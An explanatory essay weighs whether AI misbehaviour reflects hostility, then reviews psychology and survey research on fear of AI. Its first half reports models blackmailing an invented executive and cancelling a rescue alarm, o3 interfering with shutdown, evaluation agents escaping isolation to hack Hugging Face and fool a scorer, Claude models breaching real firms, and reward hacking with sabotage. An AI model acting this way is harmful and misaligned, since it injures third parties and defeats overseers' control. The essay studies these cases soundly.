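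Estep recommends that humans and AI continue to merge, as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg had already used the theory of major evolutionary transitions to ask whether humans and AI might merge. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they suggest that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that they form a single evolutionary individual, as simpler organisms did when complex cells first arose. They think the outcome would depend on how societies govern the process. Merging doesn't guarantee equality, though. The mitochondria that supply energy in our cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have survived for well over a billion years but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside the cell.

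## What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026, and whether it shows hostility

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems broke into real companies, blackmailed fictional people in a test, and wrote that machines should enslave humans. These acts alone don't show why the systems did them. A system may have harm as its goal, it may cause harm to finish a task, or it may be playing a role that its instructions or training suggested.

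A change in the situation can sometimes show the difference between these, as the court's ban did for the dam company. Researchers can also read the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. It is useful but can be misleading. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

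### Blackmail in an invented office

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model handled email for an invented firm and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails it learned that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers deliberately designed the test so that the model had to either do something harmful or fail at its goal.

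Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version of the test, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alarm that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time.

Blackmail almost disappeared when nobody planned to replace the model and its goal did not conflict with the firm's. So the models weren't trying to make Kyle miserable for its own sake, and the blackmail looks like a means to an end. But instrumental reasoning doesn't explain all of it, because many models still blackmailed Kyle, though often at notably lower rates, when the emails said the new model would share their goal. Omohundro's chess robot should accept such a replacement. The models may have been reasoning badly, or they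 may have been writing what a threatened AI does in stories.

Lynch and colleagues raised a similar doubt. A short set of emails that mentions both an affair and a shutdown reads like the setup of a story, and a model trained on human stories may continue it by using the affair as leverage. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared such research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They argued that both fields relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions, and described behaviour in human terms too readily.

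One result is some evidence against the idea that the models were only acting. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A model that was only acting should be more willing to blackmail someone when it thinks the situation isn't real. But it may have been playing a different part, that of an AI on its best behaviour in front of examiners. In either case, good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

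In shutdown experiments, observers can easily mistake the effect of unclear instructions for a survival instinct. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer before it had finished. The model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then stated plainly in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance stopped. Clarifying the priorities would not remove a fear of death, so o3 was probably just trying to finish the problems.

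### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets during an OpenAI test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. The models ran as thousands of separate agents, each with its own task, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Many of the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

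OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into another outside service and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes these actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". In terms of the dam company example, they were a means, because the agents expected the break-in to help them. A week earlier, agents had used an internal OpenAI service so heavily that it stopped working. That outage was closer to by-product harm, because it didn't help them.

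The best evidence on motive comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

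Because of an oversight by the test's designers, many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they set out to fool it. They hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

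METR understands that the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Like the aliens who destroy us because of a mistaken forecast, they did harm because of a false belief about a third party.

METR had AI systems sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason the agent wrote down | Agents out of 100 |
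|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. These two motives overlapped, and both concern passing the test. None of the seven reasons is a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. Most early accounts said the agents had gone to steal the answers, and a journalist at Platformer corrected his reporting when METR's findings came out. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

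These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully and relied on AI systems they call "often-unreliable". They could not question the unreleased model that did most of the damage. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential details, although METR took no payment and says any important omission is marked.

### What the agents knew and what they gave up

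The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided against it, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the others for permission to email a researcher for access to some data, and one refused because it considered this manipulating a person. Agents that wanted to do damage would have had no reason to hold back like this. But such scruples rarely stopped the agents from doing what seemed useful for passing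 the test, which fits the danger Hawking described better than it fits malice.

The agents also took risks that would be strange in creatures with a survival instinct. To learn how the scorer worked, some ran experiments that were likely to crash their own session or make them fail. Others recruited volunteers and pressured those that hesitated. One agent had plenty of time left but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational." These agents seem to have treated staying in operation mainly as an instrumental goal, a way to pass, and some gave it up once passing looked hopeless. A deer's drive to escape a wolf doesn't depend on another goal in this way.

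In July, agents with different tasks worked together for days, often with nothing to gain, which lends some support to Salib and Goldstein's treatment of AIs as a single player. When the agent that had started the main message board was running out of time, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. So a group of agents can pursue a goal for longer than any one of them exists. In this case the goal concerned a test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents planned anything beyond it.

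OpenAI traces much of this to training. It had trained its models to work in teams through an official tool, and thinks they generalised this to unofficial channels. Some earlier agents had also earned rewards for cheating, including one that found the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and copied it. Such cheating became more common during the training that led to the unreleased model. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to join in on the message board, while those that could pass honestly mostly had none. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one.

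Commentators interpreted the same events differently. Breunig (2026), in *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, complained that news coverage exaggerated the models' agency and hid the role of the people who had trained and tested them for these abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worried that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than humans, and that a group of them can change its own goals. Both can be right, because people can deliberately train models to work together without foreseeing what a group of them will do.

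Cotra, one of the investigators, gave the most alarmed reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Instead, she wrote, the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that after one more such jump, agents might hide a lasting presence inside an AI company and bring newer models into it. This is a judgement about a trend, and nobody knows how far away a takeover is. She also says that these agents hardly tried to deceive humans. Her scenario requires agents to want more, for longer, and to hide this from people as well as from a scorer, but it doesn't require them to hate anyone.

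### Claude and the real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, this happened in six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how willing the models were to do this, because it doesn't account for how often a model came across a real system.

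Anthropic had told these models to break into invented companies. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. A model that makes this mistake can harm a real company without hostility, so what it does after seeing evidence that the company is real reveals more about its character. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently from one another when such evidence appeared. Each was doing a different exercise, so the cause could lie in the models or in their situations.

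OpenAI's agents are the more worrying case, because many of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside the test. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to investigate what it calls the "motives" behind the most serious incidents, and how training produced those motives.

### Models that say AI should rule

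The nearest thing to open hostility came from an experiment with computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about AI, power or humanity.

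The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions the rate was 6%. The effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers about half the time.

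Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user explaining that the code was for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment. It mattered that, in the original training data, the assistant was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

The leading explanation starts with how language models are trained. They learn from human writing to produce all kinds of characters, including nurses and villains, and companies then train them to produce one helpful character reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 99 to 1 that a given text comes from the helpful character rather than a malicious one. The helpful character plants a secret security hole in 1 reply out of 1,000, and the malicious one in 1 out of 2. A single example of a secret hole then shifts the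 odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of the malicious character, which would also express malicious views on other subjects, such as who should rule the world. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change. A model does not literally do this calculation, but training that makes the examples more likely has a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Boosting the pattern made a model's answers more misaligned, and damping it made them less so. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to realign a misaligned model. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues got similar results that year by training models on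 bad medical advice, even with models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Hostile talk of this kind therefore doesn't need much intelligence.

Ordinary training can have the same result without anyone planting bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn that it could cheat on real programming tasks. As it began to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. OpenAI also accidentally rewarded some cheating before the attack on Hugging Face, though METR did not investigate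 whether the July agents had become more widely misaligned.

Saying that AI should enslave humans doesn't help a model complete any task, so these answers come closer to harm for its own sake than any break-in does. But most of them are only words, and a small amount of training can add or remove the hostility while leaving the model about as capable. The hostility looks much more like an imitation of human villains than a consequence of intelligence. When the builder in Čapek's play asks the robots why they killed everyone, they also say they were copying humans.

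### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile

If models' characters come from human writing, writing about AI may shape them most. Alexander Turner warned in 2025 that predictions of treacherous AI could help make AI treacherous, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in late 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films, where the machine protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it took on the killer's goals, which were in none of their training examples. It drew on the film's plot, which it had learned in its original training.

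Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such text on a larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only what the models read about AI. They then gave each model situations in which an AI could act well or badly and had it choose among possible actions.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices |
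|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Later training, of the kind used to make chatbots, reduced these differences but did not remove them. Similarly, in an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats. Some of the models then cheated more, but further training like that of a commercial model removed the worst of the cheating.

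Text about AI therefore seems to influence how AI behaves, and fear of hostile machines could make them slightly more hostile, as distrust does between two armed sides. But the influence in the table is limited, since removing the discussion of AI left about two-thirds of the misaligned choices in place, and extra stories of bad AI added only six points. Good examples had by far the largest effect, which suggests that companies would do better to add them than to hope people stop writing about the danger.

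The models in this study were also small by commercial standards, and they only picked actions from a list, without carrying them out. Even a model that chose at random would have made some misaligned choices. Nobody has shown that stories played a part in the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence there points to impossible tasks and rewards for cheating.

### Continuing a story, or pursuing a goal

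Boudry, who thinks that people have bred AI to be docile, explains the results of the blackmail tests with an argument from Séb Krier of Google. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will profess undying love in a romance novel. On this view, the model deceives because it learned to continue texts and deception fits the scenario.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes benefit because the trick helps it survive and pass them on. A language model in use gains nothing when it misleads a user, since its future copies don't depend on whether the user is misled. Boudry therefore speaks only of the appearance of deception. He also distinguishes two things that people call goals: the lasting drives of animals, which are tied to a sense of self,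 and the narrow targets of AI systems, which depend on context.

This fits the Terminator experiment very well, the blackmail tests fairly well, and the attack on Hugging Face less well. The agents in that attack had been given a hacking exercise, not a scene about rogue AI. Their talk of sacrifice and the collective does sound like science fiction, so their training text may have shaped their language. Their persistence has a simpler source, the rewards that earlier agents received for getting round obstacles. Boudry expects companies to notice deception and train it away, but in the training that OpenAI describes, some of the cheating went unnoticed and earned a reward. That is also a feedback loop, but it strengthens a behaviour rather than a creature's self-interest.

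The reply to Boudry and Krier is that an AI can do harm whether its motive is real or imitated. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough" when a system imitates the behaviour of deceptive people. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the intrusion whatever went on inside the agents. One of Boudry's readers used the same incident to argue that an AI that is very good at what it is optimising for can work against people without malice.

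Whether the agents were following a cue or pursuing a goal of their own still matters for predicting what a system will do next. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues against Krier that talk of AI drives is useful and predictive. If the agents were following a cue, changing it should change their behaviour, whereas if they had a firm goal of their own, they should find their way back to it. There is some evidence for each. When Hugging Face's defences blocked them, the agents kept looking for another way in. But OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers get, which encourage it to stay within bounds. An agent bent on destruction would be unlikely to stop because it was instructed to. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally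 to all 700 attackers, about seven would still remain.

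## Why unfamiliar minds frighten people: experiments and surveys

METR could study why agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents left written records. Most people who expect AI to be hostile have never read such records, and some expected it before any machine could have left them. Many of the Americans Lee surveyed in 1963 already saw the computer as a frightening thinking machine. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for such reactions, but few of their experiments involve anything as capable as today's AI. Most measure unease rather than the expectation of an attack, and someone can find a doll creepy without believing that it means them harm.

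### Fear of the unknown

In *Fear of the unknown*, the psychologist Carleton (2016) reviewed research on anxiety and proposed that fear of the unknown may be the fundamental human fear, underlying the others. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* describes one of his methods, which is to ask what lies beneath a fear, then what lies beneath the answer, and so on. Someone afraid of flying might say they fear a crash, then death, then not knowing what death is like. Carleton thinks such questions always end at some important missing information.

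People differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. Carleton defines intolerance of uncertainty as a lasting difficulty in enduring the unpleasant reaction that comes when important information seems to be missing. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires. In a common one, people rate how well each of 12 statements describes them, such as "Unforeseen events upset me greatly."

Archy de Berker and colleagues showed in 2016 that uncertainty can be more stressful than a known harm. Volunteers played a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock, and got a painful electric shock whenever there was. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when they knew a shock was coming.

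When people encounter an unfamiliar mind, they don't know what it wants, and that is the information that matters most. On Carleton's account, someone who tolerates uncertainty badly should therefore find such a mind frightening even without any sign of ill will. This fits Lee's finding that the "awesome thinking machine" view was more common among people who disliked uncertainty.

*Expecting the Worst* (Kruglanski, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that people fear an uncertain situation because they expect it to turn out badly, not because it is uncertain. Those who expect something good are curious or excited instead. The paper argues that people base these expectations on how things have turned out for them before. It gives the example of Ric Weiland, who put off his last year at Stanford in 1975 to join two school friends at their new company, Microsoft, although most new companies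 fail. The volunteers in the snake game could get only a shock or nothing, so for them uncertainty always included the chance of something bad.

Kruglanski and colleagues support their theory with experiments by Contu and others. Italian volunteers took a short general knowledge quiz and were falsely told they had done well or badly. They then imagined one of three situations and rated their feelings about it. The feedback did not affect their feelings about a pleasant situation (resting after a productive day) or an unpleasant one (being unable to rest). But when they imagined resting in a place they had never been before, those who thought they had failed the quiz felt worse about it and those who thought they had passed felt better.

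In a second experiment, some volunteers rated their feelings two days after the quiz. By then, their good feelings about the unknown place depended on how well their lives had gone rather than on the quiz. Their bad feelings still depended on the quiz, which the theory did not predict. Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that two days may be too short for bad feelings to fade.

The volunteers were imagining a night in a strange bed, so their responses are weak evidence about fear of superhuman AI. But if Carleton is right, people should become less afraid as AI becomes familiar, whereas if Kruglanski and colleagues are right, their fear should depend on what happens to them in the meantime. A clerk who lost her job to one computer system may reasonably expect little good from the next, though she has learned about employers, and little about what a machine would want.

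### Seeing an agent behind an event

Unknown minds also frighten people because people readily see minds where there are none. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) gives the usual evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors sometimes had to decide whether a rustle in the grass was the wind or a predator. Running from the wind wasted a little energy, but ignoring a predator could kill them. Natural selection therefore favoured people who were too quick to suspect a predator. Researchers call this the smoke detector principle, because a good smoke detector also goes off for burnt toast.

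If running away does a forager 1 unit of harm and failing to run from a leopard does 1,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 1,000. A sensible forager may therefore run hundreds of times when there is no leopard.

This forager can run from a possible leopard while thinking that the noise was almost certainly the wind. Similarly, a person might support strict precautions against AI without expecting it to be hostile. The rule also depends on false alarms doing little harm. If strict precautions meant giving up a useful medicine that AI would have discovered, people should want better evidence first.

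In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with an opening. Nearly all the students described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Most called the large triangle, which chased and struck the others, aggressive or something similar, but they did not describe the circle in the same way. The experiment shows how easily people see motives in movement, but also that the students judged hostility by what they saw rather than simply assuming the worst about the shapes.

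It is less clear whether danger makes people see more agents, as the leopard story suggests it does. In several experiments published in 2019, David Maij and colleagues made people feel threatened, but the threat did not reliably make them more likely to detect agents that were not there.

### Making the unpredictable understandable

When people suspect that something has a mind, they tend to give it human motives. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave three reasons why this happens more in some situations than in others. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge when they have no better guide. Lonely people look for company in pets and gadgets. People also want to understand and control what happens around them, which is easier if they think of things as having wishes and plans.

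The last of these bears most on unfamiliar minds. In an early test, volunteers attributed more human traits, such as a conscious will, to the less predictable of two dogs. People with a strong desire for control attributed more of these traits to both dogs. But the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) therefore changed how predictable the same kind of thing seemed, or rewarded people for correctly predicting its behavior. In five studies, people attributed more of a mind to things when they had more reason to want to understand them. Brain scans showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other humans' minds. In a sixth study, thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem more predictable.

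Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* quotes Epley on cars. Nobody wonders what a car wants when it starts normally, but when it fails to start, "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it." Modern AI systems fail in stranger ways than cars do, and even their makers often can't explain why, so people may well attribute minds to them too.

This explains why people imagine a humanlike mind in AI, but not why they imagine an enemy. Lonely people can see a mind in a gadget and treat it as a companion, and the users who begged OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o showed little fear of it. Waytz and colleagues mention one result that does point towards hostility. In experiments that Morewedge published in 2009, people were more likely to think that an intentional agent had caused an event if the event was bad or unexpected. OpenAI's o3 interfering with a shutdown script was both, so it was easy to conclude,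 probably wrongly, that the model wanted to live.

### Machines that seem to feel

Machines that seem too much like people cause a different kind of unease. People like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and people find them disturbing. Roboticists call this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that the unease starts when people think a machine can feel.

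In the first of three experiments, people watched a robot filmed either from the front, showing its humanlike face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and were more likely to think it could feel. In the second, which involved no face, people read about a computer that could feel, one that could plan and act, or an ordinary one, and they found the feeling computer the most unnerving. In the third, people were unnerved by a man who could not feel.

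Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar order in online experiments with written descriptions of new robots. A robot that could feel was eerier than one that could plan ahead and control itself, and the planning robot was eerier than one described only as a tool.

The main arguments that AI could be dangerous depend on its ability to plan, not on feelings. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other computers without any emotions, and Russell's coffee robot presses its button without resentment. So people in these experiments felt most uneasy about a machine's ability to feel, which matters less to the danger than its ability to plan. Someone who relied on this unease might worry too much about a crying robot nurse and too little about a dull program with no face. However, Appel's participants did find the machine that could plan eerier than the one that was just a tool, so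 their unease was partly a response to what makes a machine powerful.

### Robots as a rival group

Social psychologists who study prejudice distinguish two kinds of threat that people see in an outside group: a realistic threat to their own jobs, safety or resources, and an identity threat to what makes them special. Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck applied this distinction to robots in 2017. Some participants watched a video of robots that could supposedly disregard human commands, and others watched robots that could only obey. Those who saw the disobedient robots considered robots in general a greater threat of both kinds and were more opposed to research on robots.

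The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as suspect because it is different. The experiment partly supports this charge, because participants carried their reaction to a few robots over to all robots, as people often do with foreigners. But both videos showed robots, so the difference in reaction came from what the robots could do. A robot that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't. It is harder to see why such a robot should make people less special, so the feeling that robots threaten human identity looks more like prejudice.

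### Two papers on Stone-Age minds and AI

In 2026 two scholars argued that people misjudge AI because their minds evolved in a world without it. One is the philosopher Bracanović (2026), who suggests in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* that three evolved habits lead specialists in AI ethics to exaggerate AI's problems. They see agents too readily, treat things that merely upset them as moral wrongs, and pass on news of threats faster than other news. He adds that the subject is new, that training in ethics gives little protection against bias, and that academics build careers by finding new problems.

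When Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave people familiar moral puzzles in different orders, the order changed the judgements of professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, much as it changed everyone else's. This result gives no reason to think that experts are less biased about AI than the public, whether they fear it or are calm about it.

The rest of Bracanović's evidence is weaker, as he admits. In March 2026, he found about 595,000 Google results for "AI apocalypse" and 384,000 for "nuclear apocalypse", but these counts don't measure how much attention each danger deserves. He also points out that the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023 never happened, and that the predicted disasters did not follow. But if a danger has a one in ten chance of happening, a warning about it will look wrong nine times out of ten.

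In a paper published in June 2026, Bracanović also writes that current AI systems are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they lack intentions, emotions and desires. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and kept trying other routes when its engineers blocked them. People who described those agents as pursuing something were responding to a real pattern in their behavior, even if the agents had no intentions or desires.

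Macrine agrees that evolution explains why people first attribute minds to machines, but thinks the usual account can't explain why they continue once they know better. People apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions, or feel reassured when a chatbot "listens", even if they accept that nobody is there. She argues that throughout human evolution, anything that conversed fluently had a living body that could be hurt and die. Chatbots are the first things to converse this way without one, so the brain still concludes that someone is there, as was always true before.

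Macrine therefore predicts that the more of a living speaker's signals a system reproduces, the more people will respond to it as an agent, regardless of what they believe about it. For this reason, she expects better chatbot design to help more than educating users. Researchers could test her prediction, but her paper reports no experiment of its own. The prediction is also about whether people sense a mind, not whether they fear it.

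### What surveys have asked

Large surveys usually ask whether people worry about AI, and rarely whether they expect it to want to harm them. In June 2025 the polling company YouGov found that 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race, up from 37% in March. A person could share that concern because they expect a hostile machine, an accident, or a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot.

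Uğur and Dursun (2025), of Sakarya University in Turkey, come closer to measuring expected hostility in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. They surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024 and measured several feelings about AI separately. Scores run from 1 to 5, and 3 is the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing.

| What the questions were about | Average score |
|---|---|
| General anxiety about AI | 3.70 |
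| Suspicion that people misuse AI, for instance to monitor society secretly | 3.39 |
| Fear that machines will revolt | 3.03 |
| Anxiety about losing jobs to AI | 2.88 |
| Discomfort when interacting with AI | 2.79 |

On average, people neither expected an AI revolt nor ruled it out. They were more suspicious of what other people might do with AI than of AI itself, but feared a revolt slightly more than job losses. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.24, which suggests that people disagreed rather than that nearly everyone was undecided. If the scores were spread evenly or in a bell curve, somewhat more than a third of people scored above 3.5, meaning they leaned towards expecting a revolt.

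That third did not necessarily expect hostility. One of the three statements about revolt was that AI "may one day act against human control", which Russell's coffee robot would do without hating anyone, so the share who expect malice is probably smaller. People volunteered for the survey through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the sample was not representative and the figure cannot be generalized to Turkey as a whole, let alone the world.

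Other survey questions suggest that extinction by AI is seldom people's main fear. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 which of several threats was most likely to wipe out humanity, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported on three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, or about its benefits. They worried more about the present harms than about a future catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms.

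In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were among the two most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17.

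Dong and colleagues also asked people which of eight traits, including warmth, fairness and intelligence, a good judge or doctor should have, and whether AI could ever have them. People were more afraid when they thought AI would lack traits that a job required. This is a fear that AI will do the job badly, rather than that it will be hostile. Both fears may come from not trusting a machine to care about what humans care about.

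The theory predicted individuals' fear poorly. A person's fear was only about 1 point lower for each required trait they thought AI could have, and the number of such traits accounted for 0.4% of the variation between answers. It accounted for 40% when the researchers compared averages for each job in each country. Averaging hides people's individual reasons for giving higher or lower numbers, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to any one person's fear. That figure also partly reflected differences between the jobs, and fell to 15% when the researchers allowed for them.

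Most people in every country also overestimated how afraid others were, which may help explain why fear of AI seems so widespread. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. If fear of unfamiliar minds is a basic human instinct, culture and experience can evidently greatly strengthen or weaken it. All these surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed what people expect.

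### Does knowing more reduce the fear?

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, argue that a lack of education about AI, including its abilities and limits, is one of the biggest reasons people fear that it threatens humanity's existence. Hilliard and Kazim work for Holistic AI, an AI risk management company, but their claim can be tested. If it is right, people who know more about AI should be less afraid of it.

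Using AI doesn't seem to reduce the fear. Among the people Uğur and Dursun surveyed, those who used AI were more anxious about it in general than those who did not (averages of 3.82 and 3.60), but the two groups did not differ significantly in their fear of a revolt. Among users, those with at least six years' experience feared a revolt more than beginners did, by 0.6 of a point. However, only 55 users had that much experience, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

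Confidence with technology might matter more than using it. Uğur and Dursun conclude from a regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, that people who are confident with technology and keen to learn about AI are less anxious. But in the same data, keenness to learn correlates strongly and positively with anxiety (0.61). A factor's effect can change direction when it overlaps heavily with other factors, but they report that theirs hardly overlapped. It is hard to see how both results can be right, so neither is good evidence about the effect of learning.

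Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Fear of the singularity did not correlate significantly with how much people used AI, whether they could program, or how educated they were, though people who could not program expected slightly worse consequences. With 159 people, a correlation must reach about 0.16 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak effect, but a strong one is unlikely.

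Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who understood less about AI were generally more willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them. These people also tended to think AI less capable and less ethical than better informed people did, so being willing to use AI does not rule out fearing it.

Surveys show a sharper split in general attitudes between specialists and the public, with specialists much more optimistic. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

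Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. About two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. One version asked about people's inability to control future systems, and none required the AI to be malicious. About 15% of those invited took part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

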